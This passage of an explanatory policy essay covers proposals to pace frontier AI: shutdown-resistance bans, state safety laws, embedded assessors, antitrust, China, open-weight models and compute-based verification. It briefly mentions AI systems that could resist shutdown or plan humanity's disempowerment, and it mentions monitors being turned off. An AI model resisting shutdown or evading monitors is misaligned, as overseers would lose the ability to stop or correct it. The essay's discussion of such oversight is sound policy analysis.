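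The definition also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. The shutdown criterion is more relevant to human control because it concerns whether people can stop a system rather than its intelligence. Regulators could also test for it, though they would have to decide how hard to provoke the model into resisting shutdown. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, which brings his position somewhat closer to Amodei's.

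### State laws and the assessors inside companies

Three states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers, but only California's is in effect so far. Since January 2026, that law, SB 53, has required them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

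These laws mainly help outsiders learn what developers are doing. They make it harder for a company to quietly drop its framework or hide an accident, but a reporting deadline does little good if staff don't recognise the incident, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. The penalties are also small. New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the annualised $65 billion reported by ThePrint.

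In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) went further than the laws by calling on developers to immediately negotiate a pacing framework among themselves and let third parties verify it. The sponsors thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

Some potential verifiers already work inside the companies. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research,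 Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is a large improvement on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. An assessor who is there every week can ask why a monitor is off before anything goes wrong. However, METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank. Redactions also weaken what METR publishes, as they did in its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the quantity a pacing rule would have to measure. A law could let the assessors report confidentially to a regulator, so that the government could see the company's secrets without making them public.

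### Whose interests the rules would serve

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

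The suspicion is reasonable, but parts of the plan weaken it. The June thresholds would exempt small companies. A company looking for protection would also normally want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as opposing both. He wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum and that complying with it should not protect a developer from liability.

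Who would gain from a waiting period depends on what triggers it. If each developer had to wait whenever its new model was much better than its own last one, all of them would slow down and the leader would stay ahead. If only a model much better than anyone's had to wait, the wait would fall on the leader and the others could catch up. Anthropic would have a much stronger answer to Sacks if it supported the second version. But that version would let a company close behind the leader catch up without waiting, even though its model might be just as dangerous.

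### Competition law

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products because customers then have less choice and may pay more. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, mentioned antitrust problems in the comments that Mowshowitz collected. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

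The idea of pausing together is older than the current dispute. *Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023, set out a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Even with that support, a private agreement to pause could be unlawful, and so could the framework that the state legislators asked developers to negotiate.

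A law that binds every developer avoids most of the problem, because developers don't have to reach an agreement with their rivals. It also suits firms that would slow down only if others did, like the two firms in the earlier example choosing between caution and speed.

### Foreign rivals and open-weight models

An American law doesn't bind developers in China. Amodei has noted that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Parekh. A two-month delay would leave most of that lead, but a five-month delay could use up nearly all of it. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason. He relies on export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and supports three bills that would tighten those controls.

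Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, longer than a lead of a few months allows, so the US needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the US was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China refused. Whether the US needs an agreement depends on how long the safety work will take. The US may be able to do much of it alone if Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, but not if the work takes ten years.

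Governments have taken a few steps towards such an agreement. Amodei welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called in June for a mechanism that could coordinate a worldwide pause, and was the first frontier developer to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interprets this as a call for multilateral arms control.

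Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once its weights are public, no regulator can recall them or make users wait. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If an American developer had to wait 90 days before using its new model for AI research, anybody might by then be able to download one that was nearly as good.

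The gap is probably wider than that comparison suggests. Developers have stronger models that they haven't released, and Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Automating AI research also takes a large number of chips, which someone who has only downloaded a model doesn't have. Rivals' progress may also depend partly on American models. Anthropic accuses rivals of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American developers released stronger models less often, rivals would have less to copy. Open-weight models are therefore a better argument for keeping up defences against misuse than for giving up on pacing. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models.

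### Checking a slowdown by its computing power

No developer will slow down for long if it suspects that others are cheating. Resident assessors can inspect training records and question staff within one country, but rival states are much less likely to allow each other such access. Computing power is easier to check. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find and estimate from power consumption how heavily the chips are being used.

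They could then calculate the most training that a site could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. It performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24

operations a day. It would pass 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. Inspectors who visited once a year could easily miss a run of that length, so they would need continuous records from meters or from the chips themselves. They would also have to look for undeclared sites. And the more closely they examined what the chips were calculating, the more they might learn about a company's trade secrets or a state's military work.

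SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 7 December, would limit the use of chips directly. From 1 April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They would also have to wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security and could lead to absolute limits on capability, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz supports the bill, as do Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of its co-sponsors.

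Suppose a developer had 200,000 chips and could use at most 50% of them for research other than safety work. If customers' bills accounted for 60,000 chips and safety research for another 20,000, the remaining 120,000 would be either idle or doing other research, which is 20,000 more than the limit allows for that research. The inspector would have good reason to ask questions. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety work, because the same experiment can make a model both more obedient and more useful. Also, because the limit is a percentage, the developer could buy another 200,000 chips and double its research without breaking the rule.

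### Why thresholds for training computation go out of date

Many rules identify dangerous models by the computation used to train them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt this method: better algorithms, he wrote, have contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of these advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training computation were usually too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

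SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the most capable models may fall outside that definition, although the law still covers any developer that has trained even one larger model. Anthropic's June proposal set the threshold at 10^25, which covers more models, but capable models will eventually fall below it too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

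A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but that would eventually bring in universities and small companies. The June proposal avoids this by covering only developers that also have high revenue or spending, but a small developer could then build a dangerous model cheaply without being covered.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so his account weakens the case for thresholds on single training runs much more than the case for limiting research computing, as SB 27 would. A limit on research computing would still loosen as each chip achieved more, so the regulator would also have to measure capability. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and Parekh reports that Amodei credited the company with the idea.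 Perplexity could help a regulator decide whether a new model is so much stronger that the waiting period should apply. It wouldn't show whether the model stays within its limits. To check that, the regulator would still need tests of the model's behaviour and people inside the company that built it.
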